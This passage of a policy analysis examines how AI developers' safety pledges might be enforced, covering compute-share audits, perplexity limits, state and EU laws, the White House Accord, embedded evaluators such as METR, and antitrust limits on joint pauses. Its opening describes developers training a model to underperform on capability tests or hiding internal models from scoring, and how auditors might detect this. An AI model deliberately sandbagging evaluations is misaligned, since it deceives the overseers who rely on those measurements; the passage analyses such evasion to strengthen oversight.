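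Developers normally want high scores to attract customers, but a promise tied to the index gives them a reason to want low scores for models that no customer has seen. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might train a model to underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on such tasks to bring out its real ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for evidence of it. It also wants the index to include some private tests that developers can't prepare for.

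A developer could cheat more simply by keeping its best model out of the calculation. Epoch can't score a model it can't use, and a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. The promise would have to cover internal models, and an outside body would need access to test them, because a developer that computed the score itself would again be judging whether it had kept its own promise.

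### Moving compute under audit

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on a different measure, the share of compute a company devotes to each purpose. It suggests American law could require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for research and training that make models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the figures.

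The obvious way to evade a requirement to spend compute on safety is to label capability research as safety research. Because much research serves both purposes, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from research done with that compute, rather than ask auditors to classify it. A company that used the compute for capability work would fund the work alone and then share the benefit with its rivals. The requirement could start at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it, and rise once the rules seemed to work. A company could also meet it by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

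If safety research must be published, companies may not want to use their best methods in experiments that rivals can read, so the research could be less relevant to their most advanced models. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exemptions. It assumes in its modelling that the safety research still helps capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, which raises the effective capability share from 5 to 10 per cent.

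The customer share also has loopholes. A developer could sell computing time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The proposal therefore bans companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

A promise about shares of compute survives delay well, because auditors can check it continuously and spot a shortfall within weeks. The date when the full requirement should begin is much less certain. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The project admits that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. This is a good reason to start with a small requirement immediately,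 and the project recommends a trial at 5 to 20 per cent.

The think tank IFP has proposed a related if-then arrangement. If automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities either to safety and resilience research or to spreading the use of existing AI. A company could satisfy the second option by serving more customers, which it may have wanted to do anyway, so capability work would slow but the company might never make the promised safety investment.

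Lifland reports that Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This targets the danger more directly, but someone has to judge whether safety has improved enough. A count of chips is a cruder measure but is harder to dispute.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, and a lower value means better prediction.

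OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post containing Pachocki's proposal, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores mean the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability reaches about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

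He wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This would be release on delivery, so if the monitoring research ran late, developers would wait longer.

Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of what a model can do, because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining and stop before it crosses the limit. But the developer may discover dangerous abilities only when the model is finished.

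But a developer can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, because the measure leaves out post-training and the extra reasoning a model does when people use it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was larger and scored better than either. A limit just below GPT-4's score could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, whose additional abilities came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Companies facing a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to put more of their compute into those methods.

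The scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal systems, which outsiders can't normally use. A model trained on less code would score worse on that test, even if it was just as capable in other ways. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief suggested measuring predictions per byte of text instead, which would remove the problem with tokens but not the need for a shared test set.

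A shared test would be safer if an outside body kept the text secret and ran every company's models itself. Companies may be unable to publish their own figures even if they want to. thezvi suggests securities law could make it risky for Anthropic to do so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

Later limits would be hard to space. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half the remaining error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but a third if it is 0.50. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

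The proposal leaves most of the agreement's terms unspecified. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He doesn't say who would pay for the monitoring research either. Pachocki expects current alignment checks to work less well on stronger models, so the research may well run late. Without a funding obligation and a long-stop date, a company that reached the limit first would be waiting for research that nobody had promised to do.

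## Who could hold an AI developer to its pledge

Even a pledge with good terms needs someone outside the company who can enforce it. That person needs a legal duty to cite, the right to invoke it and a penalty large enough to matter to the company. Enforcement also depends on whether the company can end the duty by rewriting the pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Laws about safety frameworks

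California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If its framework promises a pause, the pause becomes a legal duty, but SB 53 doesn't require any developer to promise one.

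The company can also change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes quiet changes harder. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance, its main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

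SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53, so this ban may be the only part of the law that applies to the policy. Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to have followed the policy, but not by openly changing it.

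New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No company could have rewritten that standard, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Illinois lawmakers took up frontier AI in SB 315. An outside audit under a state law of this kind would make breaches easier to find, but the auditor would still measure the company against a document the company wrote.

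The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a fixed standard. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own frameworks promise. They can show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the EU's AI Office and does not proceed if a model fails them. A company that loosens its criteria therefore has to defend the change to a regulator. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models used only internally.

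The maximum fines differ greatly. The table applies them to a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a round figure that is the right order of magnitude for the largest companies.

| Law | Who can seek the fine | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Effect of rewriting the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | The new version replaces the old |
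| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.002% to 0.006% | The new version replaces the old |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | The duty to reduce systemic risk remains |

A fine can help hold a company to its word in the same way a deposit does. If a month's delay cost this developer just 1 per cent of that month's sales, it would lose about $42 million, or 42 times California's maximum fine for one violation. At that rate, the delay would have to last almost three years before the losses matched the European fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may deter the company more than the fine.

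Members of the public can't sue under any of these rules to make a developer keep its pledge. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they can sue if the company retaliates. This matters because employees are the most likely to know about a breach.

Amodei wants a federal law with firmer standards, including embedded evaluators and, as WPXI reported, "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. He describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily and hopes to formalise them, but the company can abandon them until Congress acts.

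### Why a press statement is usually not a contract

Nobody can sue OpenAI for breach of contract just because they read its 2023 promise of computing power. A contract generally needs an offer that someone can accept, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and *consideration*, meaning something that each side gives in return for the other's promise. OpenAI asked nothing of its readers in return, and even the team that was due to receive the computing power didn't know how much it would get.

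A public promise can occasionally become a contract. In 1891 an English company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its "carbolic smoke ball" as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught influenza and claimed the reward, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The advertisement named a sum and told customers exactly what to do to earn it, and the deposit helped persuade the judges that the company meant its promise.

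American courts may also enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. An OpenAI researcher who turned down another job because of the promised chips would have a better case than a member of the public. But the researcher would still have to show what OpenAI had promised, and a court would be more likely to award lost pay than computing power.

A developer that wants to be bound can sign a contract with a named beneficiary. Suppose it promises a university the use of 1,000 chips for a year but never provides them. If renting a chip elsewhere costs $2 an hour, the university can claim about $17.5 million, and the developer can't change the terms without the university's consent. A promise to delay training is harder to enforce this way. If training began early, the university could prove little loss, so it would have to ask a court to order the run stopped,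 and courts grant such orders less readily than damages.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice even without a contract, as it has with companies that ignored their own privacy policies. But it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and a company can usually avoid the charge by announcing a change before acting on it.

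### Charters and attorneys general

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its charter states a public purpose alongside profit. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance. Those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the closing price of $106.45 that WPXI gave for 30 November, $2 million buys about 18,800 Anthropic shares, which means many investment funds now qualify.

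Winning would be much harder. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it. A board could use that standard to defend either pausing or continuing. A specific clause in the charter, such as a ban on training before certain safeguards work, would bind the directors more tightly, and they couldn't remove it without a shareholder vote.

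In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own thresholds.

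These conditions are harder to escape than a company policy, because OpenAI can't remove them by editing its framework and the attorneys general could go to court over a breach. But they don't require any particular share of computing power for safety research or any minimum pause. Unless the committee intervenes, OpenAI could comply with the conditions and still break the promise it made in 2023.

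### What Anthropic owes investors

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, such as Amodei's essay, investors generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused them a loss.

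A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily made a false statement. Anthropic would have misstated a fact if it had announced that pretraining would wait until January while the run was already under way. But if it had honestly planned to wait and changed its mind in December, investors would probably have no case. Courts also tend to treat general language about values as aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the chief executive broke the ethics code the company had promoted.

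A company that secretly breaks a pause might release its next model sooner and earn more, so its investors may not be worse off. They would lose money if the share price fell when the truth came out, but damages would go to them rather than to the people the model endangered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can act without proving that any investor lost money. Even so, securities law mostly requires Anthropic to tell the truth about whether it is keeping a pledge, so it can drop the pledge if it promptly says so.

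### The White House Accord and its dates

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all three.

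The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. It contains no promise to slow down, so a company could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

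Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

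The White House named no consequence for missing a date, so a company with no auditor on 1 January would owe no penalty. The administration could criticise the company in public or treat it less favourably in other dealings, but the accord requires neither, and Trump has said AI companies should police themselves. The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies can hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply.

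The dates may still be useful because they are easy to check. If Anthropic told its shareholders that it had hired an auditor when it hadn't, they would have a definite false statement to complain about.

The Biden administration collected voluntary AI safety commitments from companies starting in 2023, but nothing bound the companies to keep them when the presidency changed hands. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The others may well have continued the work anyway, but they faced no penalty for not confirming that they would.

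### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By mid-October Anthropic had let in six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

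Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact certain information. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. It can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

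Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner's agency can fine the bank or order it to change course, while METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. Anthropic does require that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but uses access and model time that AI companies provide.

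Another METR project gives some idea of what evaluators can find. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

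METR mainly measured how quickly Anthropic's models were gaining points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rate since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
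| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

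These ranges would make Anthropic's AI research threshold hard for anyone to enforce. The threshold depends on whether progress has doubled, and a doubling falls near the middle of METR's range. A judge with all of METR's data could reasonably decide either way. Most of the METR researchers involved leaned against a crossing by July, but their colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

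Outsiders have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since a report that helped every rival accelerate would defeat its own purpose, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR.

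METR's access still revealed an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

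In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop work until it had a better argument.

### When a joint pause could be illegal

A company that pauses alone does not risk collusion, but two that agree to pause may violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law that prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which compares the benefits to competition with the harms.

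Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output. According to the law firm, a court would look much more favorably on an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own development schedule. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection.

AI developers that agreed to slow down might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The developers would be making a rather similar claim.

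The features that help a joint pause survive delay could also count against it in court. Companies that monitor one another's progress, set a common speed and penalise anyone who exceeds it are doing much of what a cartel does to control its members. If a government imposed the same limit on every company by law, the companies would not need an agreement.

In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Several executives publicly supported a slowdown in the same week, but that doesn't prove an agreement, since companies may reach the same view separately. Still, a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses, which gives company lawyers a strong reason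 to discourage even useful conversations.

### The proposed exemption

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The narrow waiver would help companies compare dangers and safeguards, but only the broad exemption would clearly protect a joint pause.

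OpenAI doubts that companies need an antitrust waiver for safety talks. Its chief lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC assured companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That assurance is a useful precedent for sharing information about dangerous AI models, but it doesn't cover agreements on how fast to develop them.

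Developers could also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from September's lawsuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) polled a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

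### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that the large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage, and this timing adds to the suspicion.

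Amodei responds to doubts about Anthropic's motives by pointing to the revenue and lead the company has given up for its mission. But even a sincere company can propose a rule that happens to hurt its rivals, so the rule's effect matters more than the company's motives.

Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for audits. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, and 5 per cent for one with $100 million. The critics are right that a fixed cost like this favours large companies, and the usual remedy is to exempt smaller ones, as SB 53 does from its main duties. A speed limit that applies only to the most advanced models has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while their rivals catch up. It would protect the leaders if it also stopped rivals from overtaking them.

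The critics' case is strongest against a private agreement under a broad exemption, because the leading companies would set the limit, decide who had to obey it and judge whether anyone had broken it. A public law could still favour the leading companies if they had too much influence over how it was written, but smaller companies could argue against it before it passed and challenge it in court afterwards.
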